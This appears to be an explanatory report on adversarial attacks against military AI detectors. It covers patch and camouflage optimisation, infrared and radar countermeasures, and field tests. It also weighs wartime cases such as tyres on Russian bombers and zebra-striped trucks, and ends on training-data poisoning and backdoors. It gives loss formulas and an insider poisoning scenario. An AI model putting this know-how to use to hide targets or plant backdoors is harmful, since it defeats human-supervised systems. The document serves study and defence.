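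The same calculation shows that a patch has less effect when the drone is higher. If the drone flies twice as high, the roof covers about a quarter as many pixels, or 125, and the same paint lowers the score by only 0.63. Bolder paint cannot make up the difference, because an average change of 0.5 is already the maximum on a roof of uniform colour. (Half of the pixels need to get lighter and half darker, and a dark pixel at 0.2 can rise by 0.8 or fall by 0.2, which averages 0.5.) Real detectors are more complex. They usually rely more on the pixels of the object than on those of a distant field, which helps the patch, and a launcher that looks smaller also gives the detector less to recognise.

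The owner also needs one pattern that works in every image the drone might take. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, wrote this requirement into the calculation. Instead of the loss on one image, they optimised an average:

best patch = the p that maximises E[log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))]

Here p is the patch, and ŷ is the label the attacker wants. A pastes the patch into a background image x at a location l, after a transformation t such as rotation or resizing. Pr is the model's probability for ŷ, and E is the average over random choices of x, l and t. The computer pastes the current patch into a batch of random scenes, calculates the gradient of the average, changes only the patch's pixels and repeats with new scenes.

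This approach builds on Expectation Over Transformation, a method Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues devised for patterns on solid objects in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). They rendered a textured 3D object from many angles and distances and under different lighting, and averaged the result over 40 views at a time. For objects they meant to print, they also simulated camera noise and printing errors. They made 200 textures for ten objects, such as a car and a teddy bear, and designed each texture to produce a randomly chosen wrong label. In simulation, the classifier gave the chosen label in 83% of views on average. The best-known example is a printed turtle that the classifier usually labeled a rifle.

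Athalye and colleagues found that fooling a model from a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the object. A launcher's owner who knew that drones always passed at the same height could use a subtler pattern than one who had to prepare for any height, direction and time of day.

### Hiding, relabelling or inventing a target

An attacker may want a detector to miss a launcher, to classify it as a lorry, or to report a launcher where there is only a milk tanker. These errors have very different consequences in war, and each requires a different calculation to produce.

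To hide a vehicle, the attacker has to push down every candidate box that covers it, because one box above the threshold is enough to give it away. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, minimised this sum:

loss = highest objectness score + 0.01 × non-printability + 2.5 × total variation

Objectness is the detector's confidence that a box contains an object of any kind. Non-printability penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and total variation penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. These two penalties keep the computer from producing a pattern that works only on a screen.

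A patch also has to keep hiding the vehicle from one video frame to the next. Zhang and colleagues calculated that even if a patch worked in 99% of frames, a detector watching video at 30 frames per second would find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, which could be enough for tracking software to follow it. They assumed that errors in different frames are independent, but neighbouring frames look alike, so the detector's misses would probably come in longer runs.

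An attacker can make a detector label a launcher as a lorry by raising the "lorry" score and lowering the "launcher" score. NIST calls this a targeted attack because the attacker chooses which wrong label the detector gives. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do. The detector still draws a box around the launcher, so an analyst who looks inside the box may recognise it. Relabelling works best where software discards everything labelled "lorry" before a person sees it.

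Making a detector report a target that isn't there should be easier than hiding a real one, since the attacker needs only one detection box to score above the threshold. But the attacker could also park a plywood launcher in a field, which might fool both the detector and the analyst.

These differences make results from image classifiers a poor guide to military detectors. A classifier gives one label to a whole image, so a conspicuous patch can determine that label regardless of what else the image shows. Brown and colleagues produced a patch that made classifiers label images "toaster". They expected an object detector to report a toaster at the patch and leave the rest of the image unaffected. By that reasoning, a "lorry" patch beside a launcher would give the analyst a false box for the lorry and a correct one for the launcher.

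### Why an attack on one model can work on another

An attack calculated on a substitute model often transfers, meaning that it also works on the real one, partly because models trained for the same job tend to draw similar boundaries between labels. NIST cites research showing that success depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the substitute is. Attackers can improve their chances by calculating one pattern against several substitutes. Brown and colleagues built a patch using four classifiers and tested it on a fifth, where it worked much better than a photograph of a real toaster.

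Attacks built on one model are usually somewhat weaker when transferred to another. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier to resist attacks, and it was right 46% of the time against attackers who had its weights but more than 64% of the time against attacks built on another model.

Some apparent transfer may be obstruction, because any large object on a vehicle covers part of it. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) studies views from almost directly overhead and compares its patch with a control of the same size on every model to account for this. Without such a control, an army could buy a calculated pattern that works no better than a plain cover of the same size.

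### RAND's test of what knowledge is worth

Zhang and colleagues measured how much each piece of knowledge about a model helps an attacker. They used CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels and showing one of ten things, such as a car, a dog or a ship. The defender's model was a small network that labelled 73% of clean images correctly. The attacker used the fast gradient sign method to alter 10,000 images that the model had not been trained on. An attacker without the model's weights had to train a substitute, and used a wrong guess at the design when the design was unknown.

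| What the attacker knows | Defender's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Weights, design and training images | 8% |
| Design and training images, but not the weights | 10% |
| Training images only | 16% |
| Design only | 15% |
| None of these | 18% |

Having the training images helped an attacker about as much as knowing the model's design, and an attacker who had both did almost as well as one who had stolen the model. Zhang and colleagues also blurred the images used to train the uninformed attacker's substitute model, to imitate a different camera. This raised the defender's accuracy under attack only from 18% to 20%.

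Blind guessing among ten equally common labels would be right 10% of the time, so all five attacks came close to making the model useless. This left little room for differences between them. Weaker attacks might have shown a larger advantage for the attacker with more knowledge.

The toy dataset let Zhang and colleagues train many models with little computing power and compare them by changing one condition at a time. The result shows that secrecy alone does not make a model safe, but the percentages do not apply to a battlefield. CIFAR-10 images are very similar to one another, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may have made the attacker's substitute unusually close to the real model. An enemy with a few hundred photographs of its own launchers, taken from the ground, would probably build a much worse substitute for a drone's detector.

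The test also favored the attacker by allowing changes to every pixel. The model only had to name the one object in each picture, not find it in a landscape. It was also far less accurate than public models for the same images. Zhang and colleagues advise the US Defense Department to repeat the test on the models it uses.

### Vehicles and soldiers seen from above

Zhang and colleagues computed patches to fool three detectors trained on aerial images of vehicles and other objects, using full knowledge of each detector. Detection fell to nearly zero when they pasted the patches into the images digitally, but printed patches were much less effective.

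Woo and Lee also assumed full knowledge of the detector, in this case YOLOv3, an older model that they had trained further on overhead pictures of cars. Their most effective digital design placed three patterned strips on the ground around the car. It reduced the objectness score by 86% on average, which would take a score of 0.83 down to about 0.12. This suggests that the detector relied partly on the surroundings. When they printed both designs, a patch on the car's roof worked better than the strips, so the pattern that works best digitally may not work best in real use. Including simulated weather when calculating the patterns did not reliably help.

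Other researchers cover the whole vehicle. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) uses CARLA, a driving simulator, to photograph a painted vehicle every two degrees around a full circle, from eight elevations between ground level and 60 degrees. These 1,440 viewpoints would be expensive to test with a real vehicle, but they don't include the steeper angles from which a surveillance drone may look down.

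Some methods work without the detector's weights. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes an early one, in which the attacker trains a neural network to imitate both the simulator and the detector. The attacker then searches for the camouflage that gets the lowest score from the imitation. According to the review, this line of research is expected to have a huge impact on military applications.

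People may notice bright, calculated patterns, so two studies present camouflage meant to fool detectors without attracting human attention. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) uses an image generator to repaint vehicles in ways that should look natural to people. *VFACamou* (2026) does something similar for clothing seen from drones, with tests on eight detectors.

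*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), by researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes patterns closer to what armies already wear. They look like splinter camouflage, which consists of angular patches in a few colours. The computer cannot change the colours, which come from a fixed palette, but it moves 256 points around the pattern. Each part of the fabric takes the colour of the nearest point.

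The researchers put these patterns on the clothes of computer-generated people and measured average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. The detector scored 0.70 with random patterns in a dark "night" palette and 0.26 with calculated patterns in the same colours. With four other palettes, the score fell by at least 0.3. Because the random patterns used the same colours and the same number of points, the difference must come from the calculation.

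The patterns also transferred to other versions of YOLO, a popular family of detectors, with an average fall of 0.37. The fall ranged from 0.18 for the most resistant model to 0.51 for the least. This suggests that an attacker may not need to know which version the enemy uses, although all the models tested belonged to one family.

The patterns are vulnerable to changes in colour. Repainting one in another palette largely removed its effect, and it tolerated only limited changes to a single colour. Mud, fading and evening light change the colours a camera records, so a uniform might lose much of its protection in the field. The researchers left physical tests for later and explicitly do not claim that their patterns would hide a real soldier.

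### Infrared

A printed pattern may not show up on an infrared camera. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) explains that such cameras record the heat objects give off instead of the light they reflect, so an attacker has to make parts of the target look hotter or colder. One way is to use materials with different emissivity, which is how readily a surface gives off heat as radiation. Two surfaces at the same temperature can look different to the camera if their emissivity differs.

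*AdvDyn* (2026) calculated an infrared patch of this kind against the detector YOLOv5. The patch succeeded in 81% of cases, and the detector's average precision fell from 98% to 38%. The patch's size and contrast with the surroundings mattered most, so part of the effect may come from covering a warm object with something that looks cold, which an insulating blanket would also do.

A military drone may carry both visible-light and infrared cameras. Some Ukrainian drones apparently do, since their software compares a target's surface with its engine heat. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues thought that adding a second type of sensor would probably defeat adversarial attacks, which at the time worked on only one type. Researchers have since started to design patches that work on both. *MEC-Patch* (2026) tests one on paired visible and infrared drone pictures of vehicles, with the patch covering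 at most 30% of the box around the target. To make such a patch, an attacker has to find materials with both the right colour and the right emissivity, which leaves fewer patterns to choose from.

### Radar

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from the echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects along its path. It works at night and through cloud, but its images are hard for people to read, so armies have a strong reason to use software to read them. *ARMOR* (2026) argues that the noise and low contrast of radar images make classifiers more sensitive to small changes than they are with ordinary photographs. Some attacks, such as the slight bending of the finished image in *SRAW-Attack* (2026), would require access to the enemy's files.

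A physical attack could use corner reflectors, each made of three metal plates joined at right angles. They send radar pulses back towards the source and appear as bright spots. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulated reflectors 30 centimetres wide on and around military vehicles such as the T-62 tank. Because an attacker might not know where the radar would be, their program looked for arrangements that worked best on average over many viewing angles. It used an evolutionary search, which combines and alters the best arrangements found so far, so it needed the model's scores but no gradient.

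Before the attack, the classifier correctly identified 99.6% of the vehicles in its test images. Four well-placed reflectors made it misidentify a vehicle 69% of the time, and eight raised this to 82%. Four reflectors in random positions caused errors only 7% of the time, so the bright spots alone explain little of the effect. An arrangement calculated using this classifier also worked on a different one 77% of the time, though the attack transferred less well between other pairs of models.

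In these relabelling attacks, the classifier receives a small image with a vehicle already in the centre and only has to identify its type. Any wrong type counts as a success for the attack, even if the classifier labels a tank as a howitzer and the tank therefore remains a target.

Zhang and colleagues had earlier simulated a reflector of about the same size against a detector that had to find vehicles in a wider scene as well as classify them. Placing a reflector at the centre of each vehicle cut the detector's mean average precision (average precision averaged over vehicle types) from 57% to 32%. Placing reflectors at random in the scene had no effect. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought its mean average precision back up to 56%.

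They concluded that reflectors were a poor way to hide, because bright spots in a radar image usually mean man-made objects, and an analyst might send a drone with a camera to look. Lemeire and colleagues see less need for subtlety, since people struggle to interpret radar images and may leave that task to the software. Which view is right depends on whether anyone checks the bright spots. Neither team tested a reflector with a real radar, and Lemeire and colleagues found no one else who had physically demonstrated such an attack.

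## Evasion in field tests and in war

### A Jeep in the desert

Few researchers have put a printed adversarial patch on a vehicle and flown a drone over it. Zhang and colleagues did this for their RAND study, in which a Jeep Wrangler stood in for a valuable vehicle that an enemy would want to hide. They drove it around a remote property with some buildings, dense foliage and open high desert. A professional drone photographer filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres), with and without patches. Some patches were on the Jeep, and others lay on the ground along its route.

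The video was then run through the same three object detectors that the patches had almost completely defeated in digital tests. The detectors shared a design but had different training images. Two were trained on satellite pictures of cities and suburbs, and the third on drone footage of a Humvee in a desert.

Zhang and colleagues used the detectors' own training images for the digital tests. Several conditions changed at once in the outdoor tests. Two of the detectors had not been trained on desert scenes, and none had a "Jeep" label. One often classified the Jeep as a building. Even so, without patches, all three drew a box around the Jeep in most frames.

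The patches disrupted the detectors' bounding boxes only when the drone flew at about 100 feet or lower. Above that height, the camera could no longer capture the patterns clearly. In example frames from 100 feet, the detectors reported two separate objects where there was one Jeep.

Even the low-altitude result falls short of what an army would need to hide a vehicle. The digital test's scoring system would probably count a Jeep split between two boxes as a miss, because a box has to overlap closely with the true one. But an analyst would see two boxes on the screen and look at the spot. Zhang and colleagues also give no success rate for the printed patches, so their test shows more clearly when the attack stopped working than how often it worked before that.

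They concluded that a patch would have to be at least as big as a football field, because real surveillance aircraft are much farther away. In their example, an aircraft at 25,000 feet watches from 250 kilometres away. A patch that large could protect a fixed site but not a moving vehicle.

That conclusion depends on the camera. A long lens enlarges both a distant launcher and the patch on its roof. If the image is detailed enough for a detector to recognise the launcher, it will probably also show the coarser parts of the pattern. The number of pixels covering the vehicle is therefore a better guide than the aircraft's height. The football-field argument is strongest for wide images, where a vehicle is only a small blob and any patch on it would be even smaller.

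### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues also argued that video would defeat even a nearly perfect patch. They estimated that, at 30 frames per second, a patch that fails in 1% of frames would fail once every 3.3 seconds, or about 180 times in ten minutes. This estimate treats the frames as independent.

Suppose instead, more realistically, that the failures come in runs of one second. The patch still fails in 1% of frames, but this now means about one run every 100 seconds, or six in ten minutes. The surveillance team still finds the launcher, perhaps more easily, because tracking software can follow a vehicle for a whole second but might discard a single detection as noise.

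The assumption of independence matters much more for an attack drone that has only a few seconds to find a target. In five seconds of video, or 150 frames, the chance of at least one detection is 78% if the frames are independent, but about 6% if the failures come in one-second runs. A patch could therefore save a launcher from a drone that passes once, even if it would be useless against one that circles overhead all afternoon.

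However, the patch has to work at the distance from which the drone searches. Ukraine uses the Hornet, a US-made attack drone with AI guidance, against Russian supply trucks. A Russian military blogger quoted in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* wrote that it usually flies along roads at a height of around 200 metres. Videos show it marking a truck with a red square and then diving. RAND's patches stopped working above about 30 metres, so they would not work against a Hornet with a similar camera while it was choosing its target.

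The pattern would become clear only at the end of the dive. At an assumed 50 metres per second, the drone covers the last 30 metres in 0.6 seconds, or 18 frames. By then it may only need to keep following the spot it has already marked, which doesn't require recognising a truck.

### Two tests from 2026

Woo and Lee had more success outdoors. They printed their roof patch on a sheet of about 119 by 84 centimetres, which covered much of a car's roof, and filmed the car from about 40 and 60 metres. The patch cut the detector's objectness score to between 20% and 34% of its normal value. A car that normally scored 0.83 would then score between 0.16 and 0.28, too low to be detected at a threshold of 0.6.

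Both heights are above the 100 feet at which RAND's patches failed, so that figure is not a general limit. The two teams used different cameras, vehicles and detectors, and any of these could explain the difference. Some of the effect may also come from simply covering the roof with a large sheet.

The strips that worked best in Woo and Lee's digital test were 3.2 metres long but only 20 centimetres wide, which is four pixels in an image where each pixel covers 5 centimetres of ground. Woo and Lee attribute the roof patch's better performance outdoors to its more consistent visibility.

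*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* describes this loss of detail more exactly. The researchers designed a 2-metre vehicle-roof decal as a grid of 256 by 256 coloured cells. In their aerial images, each pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of ground, so the decal was only about 36 pixels across and the camera blended about 50 cells into each pixel. While calculating the pattern, they therefore removed detail that the camera could not record. They also printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, and used only colours that their printer could reproduce.

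Even in simulation, the calculated pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points to the attack's success against object detectors, compared with a control patch of the same size. Most of the apparent success came from having an object of that size on the vehicle, whatever its pattern. The calculated pattern did better against some segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes.

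Their test with printed decals found no sign that the attack worked, but it could not rule out a success rate of up to 13.3%. The simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the test was too small to show whether the decals had failed or had worked as well as expected.

Earlier field tests had mixed results too. The decal study cites Du and colleagues, who put patches on and around real cars and reported that the attack worked against an overhead detector, and den Hollander and colleagues, who found that patches lose their effect with distance. Hartnett and colleagues concluded that printed patches are much harder to use against overhead detectors than earlier work had suggested. But Hartnett also co-wrote the RAND study, so the two studies should not count as independent findings.

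A pattern can still work after being printed and photographed. But in both RAND's test and Woo and Lee's, the attacker had full knowledge of the detector and the target was a civilian vehicle. An army hiding a real launcher would usually have to guess which detector the enemy was using.

### Radar reflectors and altered voices

For other sensors, Zhang and colleagues relied on simulations and recordings. They had no large radar scenes containing military vehicles, so they pasted small radar images of vehicles into wider landscapes and added the calculated reflection of a one-foot reflector. The simulated reflectors reduced much of their radar detector's precision, but retraining restored nearly all of it.

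They also looked for the best positions for three reflectors. On a few images, they had a computer try every possible position, and the reflectors were most effective when they were close together near a single vehicle. An army with only a few reflectors would therefore do better to use them all on its most valuable launcher than to spread them across a convoy.

The detector's recovery after retraining is encouraging for the defender, but the test was fairly easy because the reflector was still in the same place, at the centre of the vehicle. Zhang and colleagues did not test larger reflectors, which they expected could hide a scene completely. Hiding the scene would defeat a human analyst too, and retraining cannot help a detector find a vehicle that is not visible in the image.

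The audio test used recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers to compare a calculated attack with much simpler tricks. In the scenario, an army intercepts enemy radio messages and uses software to identify the speakers. The enemy wants to defeat the software while its own soldiers can still understand the messages.

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
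| Calculated attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

RAND's "slow" attack lowered a recording's sampling rate, which is the number of times per second that it measures the sound. Lowering the rate by just 10% seriously damaged the software's accuracy, although a human listener would not notice the difference. This simple change was far more effective than the calculated attack.

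However, the comparison was unfair to the calculated attack, which Carlini and Wagner designed to fool speech-to-text software. It adds faint noise that makes the software write words chosen by the attacker. Zhang and colleagues used it to make the software transcribe "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward", without audibly changing the recording. They then tested it on speaker identification, where an attack designed for that task might have done much better. They mention one, FAKEBOB, that fooled speaker-recognition systems 70–100% of the time when played through the air, though in quiet rooms with the microphone next to the loudspeaker.

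Battlefield radio is much noisier. When Zhang and colleagues sent clips over a radio link, static made even the unaltered ones useless for automatic transcription. The calculated attack's one advantage was that it was hard to spot. The simpler changes left clear statistical traces, so an army with a large collection of normal recordings could learn to recognise them.

Zhang and colleagues studied only ways of hiding a target or a speaker. They left decoys for later work because of their sponsor's preference and limited time and resources. They concluded that adversarial attacks pose less risk than academic research implies, but this conclusion does not cover attempts to make a detector report false targets.

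### Calculated patterns, unfamiliar appearances and decoys

Since 2023, journalists and officials have described several Russian measures in the war against Ukraine as attempts to fool AI. These measures would require different things of the attacker. To design a calculated pattern, the attacker needs a model whose scores or gradients can guide the work. An unfamiliar appearance is simpler, because the attacker only changes how a vehicle looks and hopes that the detector was not trained on anything similar. An ordinary decoy is a fake target, such as a wooden gun, that may fool people as well as software.

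If every truck in a detector's training pictures is plain green, the detector may rely on large areas of green, which a new coat of paint would remove. But nobody has calculated whether the paint will lower the detector's score for the truck, leave it unchanged or raise it.

In the simple detector used earlier to explain patches, a calculated pattern on a roof of 500 pixels lowered the score by 2.5, while equally bold random changes would typically move it by only about 0.11 in either direction. This comparison is rough. Real detectors respond to edges and shapes as well as to single pixels, so broad stripes could have a larger effect than random changes did here. Still, in the German simulation of camouflage clothing, calculated patterns impaired detection far more than random ones in the same colours.

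### Tyres on bombers

In late August 2023, satellite images showed strange coverings on Russian bombers at the Engels-2 airbase, roughly 300 miles from the Ukrainian border. Sharper images showed they were tyres. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* counted at least five Tu-95MS and three Tu-160 bombers with tyres on top of the fuselage. On some of the Tu-95s, the tyres extended along the wings.

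The War Zone, a US defence news site, thought the tyres were meant to confuse the Neptune, a Ukrainian anti-ship missile that Ukraine had just adapted to hit targets on land, though the satellite images do not show why they were there. A Ukrainian official told the site that the missile flies to a set location using satellite navigation, then uses an infrared camera to look for a target that matches a stored image. Such missiles generally abort the attack if they cannot find a match, and tyres might change the aircraft's infrared outline enough to prevent a match.

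The timing supports this explanation. Ukraine first used the adapted Neptune on August 23, days before the tyres appeared. Earlier attacks on the base by simple drones had not led Russia to use any such covering. But the missile's reported range was about 250 miles, too short to reach Engels-2 without changes. Russia may have been preparing for a longer-range version, or the tyres may have had another purpose. Some observers thought they gave physical protection against drones.

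A year later, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in a public discussion of AI that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft from above once there are tyres on its wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presented this as US military confirmation of its theory. In the quoted remarks, however, she describes how computer vision models respond to tyres, but does not explain Russia's motive or mention a missile that missed. She called it a "classic unclassified example", which suggests somebody had tested it, but she gave no figures.

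Moore's example and the Neptune also differ technically. Comparing a camera image with a stored picture does not necessarily involve machine learning. If the Neptune uses an older matching method, the tyres were a countermeasure against image matching, and they might work on a learned detector only by coincidence.

In either case, the tyres made the aircraft look unfamiliar, but no one has published a measurement of their effect on a real weapon. Ground crews also had to remove them before each flight and put them back afterwards, and the rubber could feed a fire started by even a small drone.

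### Repainted warships

In 2023, Russia painted large parts of some Black Sea Fleet warships black. The War Zone linked this to the Storm Shadow, a British-supplied cruise missile that also uses an infrared camera and stored images to find its target. The paint appeared at about the time Ukraine started using the missile. According to the site, it was a special type that suppresses infrared, which would break up the ship's outline.

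Russia may have had better information about this weapon than about most, because its forces recovered a relatively intact Storm Shadow for study. If engineers could run the missile's image-matching software, they could test paint schemes against it before painting a ship. But there is no public evidence that they did, and the main support for the whole explanation is the timing of the new paint. The War Zone reports no missile that missed a ship because of the paint.

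Russia also painted the outlines of Tu-95 bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, next to real aircraft. A decoy at a naval base combined the outline of a submarine with a fake conning tower. These ordinary decoys probably wouldn't fool a careful analyst, since journalists identified them from commercial satellite images, but they might fool a missile that compares shapes in its last seconds of flight.

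### Striped trucks and Hornet drones

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks with bold white patterns began to appear on social media. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified two makes of truck, Ural and KAMAZ, and at least two designs, one with fairly straight zebra stripes and one with swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both designs covered most of the truck, including the wheels and tyres.

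Pro-Russian bloggers were the first to explain the paint, saying it was meant to confuse the automatic tracking systems of enemy drones. One named the Hornet in particular. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (Modern Ghana, 2026) quotes James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare expert at Cornell University, as saying the purpose was "almost certainly" to make targeting harder for drones. This case is stronger than the one about the tyres because the patterns make a truck easier for a person to see, which would be a strange choice if the army were only worried about human observers.

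The stripes have a different aim from the "dazzle" paint on ships in the First World War, with which people often compare them. Dazzle paint made it harder for a submarine crew to judge a ship's course and speed, which they needed to aim a torpedo. A drone that can follow a truck with its camera does not need that estimate, so the stripes would have to stop it from recognising the truck.

Several experts thought this was possible. Geert De Cubber, of Belgium's Royal Military Academy, explained in Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* that Russian vehicles often have similar paint and markings, which a detector learns, so a very different pattern may reduce its accuracy. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said that the paint pushes trucks "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer resemble the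 images the model was trained on.

Others doubted that the stripes would work. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian organisation Project Ploughshares, told the same journalists as Rogers that Ukrainian drones reportedly use thermal cameras as well as ordinary ones. White stripes barely change the heat of an engine, so they would offer very little protection against a drone that relied mainly on heat. One of the Russian bloggers who wrote about the stripes also thought they were unlikely to affect modern drone software. His doubt is more persuasive than a Ukrainian's would be because his own side had painted the trucks, but he had no measurements either.

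Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, had access to combat results. In United24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026), he said the paint would do nothing to stop his units from burning the trucks. But he was speaking on a military television channel and had good reason to discourage the enemy. He gave no figures, and he spoke on June 3, days after the first photographs appeared.

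Ukraine has since had many chances to measure the effect. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months before September, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance. A useful test would compare how often the software marked striped and plain trucks on the same roads, at similar distances and in similar light. Ukraine may have the video to do this but has not published a comparison.

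Published strike videos cannot replace such a test. A video of a Hornet hitting a striped truck would show that the paint does not always work. But if the software fails to notice a truck, the drone flies past and there is no strike to show, so even a thousand videos of successful strikes would be little help in estimating how many trucks the drones missed.

The human operator also affects the result. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian government defence technology platform, said a person authorises every drone strike. According to Euromaidan Press, Hornet operators can confirm or change targets the drone has picked out, and one operator can supervise several drones. An operator watching the right screen will probably notice a zebra-striped truck at once, but one supervising five drones may look only when the software marks something, so the stripes could save the truck if they keep the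 software from marking it. Newdick therefore thought the paint was probably meant to work while a drone was searching for targets, before the final attack.

Any benefit may be temporary. Humphreys said in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* that developers would have to retrain the model on thousands of images of painted vehicles, and that Russia could then change the pattern and force them to retrain it again. Moore had made a similar point about the tyres, saying that retraining is largely wasted if it takes six months and the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day.

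Developers may not have to wait for thousands of photographs of striped trucks. They can add stripes to computer-generated trucks and train on those, while Russia has to repaint real trucks one at a time. Once a detector has learned the pattern, it may find a striped truck more easily than a plain one. Newdick points out that nothing else on the battlefield looks similar, so a drone could search for the stripes. However, Marijan warned that a model trained too heavily on one pattern could react to a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design on a building.

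No public evidence suggests that anyone used a model to calculate the stripes. The photographs show different designs on different trucks, whereas an army with an effective calculated pattern would want to copy it accurately onto all of them. Appearance alone cannot show whether a pattern was calculated, because some calculated patterns look like ordinary camouflage. Better evidence would be a design file, exact copies on many vehicles, or proof that Russia had run a Hornet's software. Until such evidence appears, the stripes, like the tyres, are best understood as an unfamiliar appearance. There is not yet a public example of a calculated pattern from the war.

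### Decoy guns in a Chinese exercise

The best-documented success against AI-assisted targeting came from ordinary decoys in a military exercise. Defense One describes a night artillery battle at Zhurihe, a Chinese training ground in the Gobi Desert. The Blue Force fired at what it took to be the Red Force's guns and appeared to destroy them in waves. When Blue began to move to avoid return fire, exercise officials stopped the battle and revealed that Blue had already lost more than half its fire units.

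The Red commander explained afterwards that many of the targets had been fake. Red had set out decoy guns and what he called "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. Both fooled Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting. By firing at these false positives, Blue wasted shells and revealed the positions of its own guns.

Unlike the Russian cases, the exercise had a measured outcome, but it does not isolate the effect on AI. Nobody repeated the battle without the targeting software, or with real guns in place of the decoys. Human gunners have fired at dummy guns in many wars, so Blue might have lost just as badly without AI. The explanation also comes from the winning commander, whose army wants its troops to practise deception.

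The stand-ins may have mattered more than the guns. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, made a similar point in 2024 when he said an inflatable F-35 would not be enough to fool an enemy with advanced algorithms. The War Zone quotes him as saying that a decoy must also imitate a real aircraft's signature and the normal pattern of activity around it. An army can do this without access to the enemy's model, as long as it knows what its own forces look like to the enemy's sensors.

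## Poisoned training data and backdoors

Painted stripes, tyres and decoys act on a detector already in service. An attacker has to plant a backdoor earlier, during training, and it takes effect when its trigger appears, such as the orange square on the launcher's roof in the invented case. The launcher's owner can use the backdoor from the first day of a war, without capturing a drone to look for a weakness.

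### How a backdoor gets into a detector

Vassilev and colleagues trace the method to BadNets, which Gu and colleagues published in 2017. Gu's team added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and changed their labels to one the team had chosen. The trained classifier then gave that label to any picture with the patch.

In the invented case, suppose the accomplice at the labelling firm slips 300 pictures of launchers with orange squares, all labelled "lorry", into the army's 10,000 training images. The developers then train the detector as usual. The training program cannot tell a false label from a true one, so it reduces the loss on both groups of images. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, write the sum like this:

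total loss = Σ L(f(x), y) over clean images + Σ L(f(T(x)), η(y)) over poisoned images

Here f is the detector, x is an image, y is its correct labels and L is the loss on one image. T adds the trigger to the image, and η replaces the correct labels with the attacker's.

Both parts of the sum can be small at the same time. For example, the simple detector from earlier, which adds up weighted pixel values and reports a launcher if the total is positive, could have one extra input that is 1 if the image contains an orange square and 0 otherwise. No clean image contains a square, so the weight on this input has no effect on clean images. The poisoned launchers score +2 but have the label "lorry", so training pushes the weight down, perhaps to −5. A launcher with a square now scores −3 and goes undetected, while every other launcher still scores +2. In a real detector, the same weights respond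 to many features, so a backdoor may also reduce accuracy on clean images.

Clean test images cannot reveal the backdoor because they contain no orange squares. Setting aside some of the labelling firm's pictures for testing will not reveal it either, because the few that contain the square will also have the false label. When the detector calls these launchers lorries, the test will count its answers as correct.

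The owner then only has to paint a square on each launcher before moving it. Unlike a calculated patch, the square can be plain and large enough to see from a drone. But the detector has to recognise it at any size and anywhere in the frame. Liu and colleagues trained a detector with a trigger that was always in the top left corner. When they tried the trigger in 144 positions, it worked only about 4% of the time on average. They got around this by photographing a mug from several angles and pasting it into the training images at different sizes and positions. The accomplice would need similarly varied pictures of the orange square.

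Another difficulty for the attacker is that a detector can draw two boxes around one object. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoors in three detectors using COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. Altering only images and labels made the detectors report the attacker's chosen class for more than 99% of the objects with the trigger, but they also reported the true class for 45% to 76% of those objects. An analyst looking at the launcher might therefore see one box marked "lorry" and another marked "launcher". Attacks that altered only the data to make the detectors miss objects succeeded 29% to 98% of the time, depending on the method and the detector.

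An attacker who controls the training itself can do better. Dunnett and colleagues added a penalty to the loss that rose steeply whenever the model recognised an object with the trigger. The model then missed these objects 97–98% of the time. In a separate test with traffic signs, the same method worked 93–98% of the time with digital triggers but only 60–85% of the time on photographs of real signs with physical triggers.

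### Poisoning without a trigger or false labels

Targeted poisoning makes a model fail, without a trigger, on a few inputs that the attacker chose in advance. For example, if one launcher has an unusual crane, the accomplice could label every picture of it "lorry". The detector might then miss that launcher and still find the others. The owner would not have to paint anything on the launcher, but could not extend the protection to a second one later.

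In clean-label poisoning, the attacker can alter the training images but not their labels. Vassilev and colleagues consider this more realistic when someone else does the labelling, though it typically takes more poisoned images. The attack can produce either a targeted failure or a backdoor.

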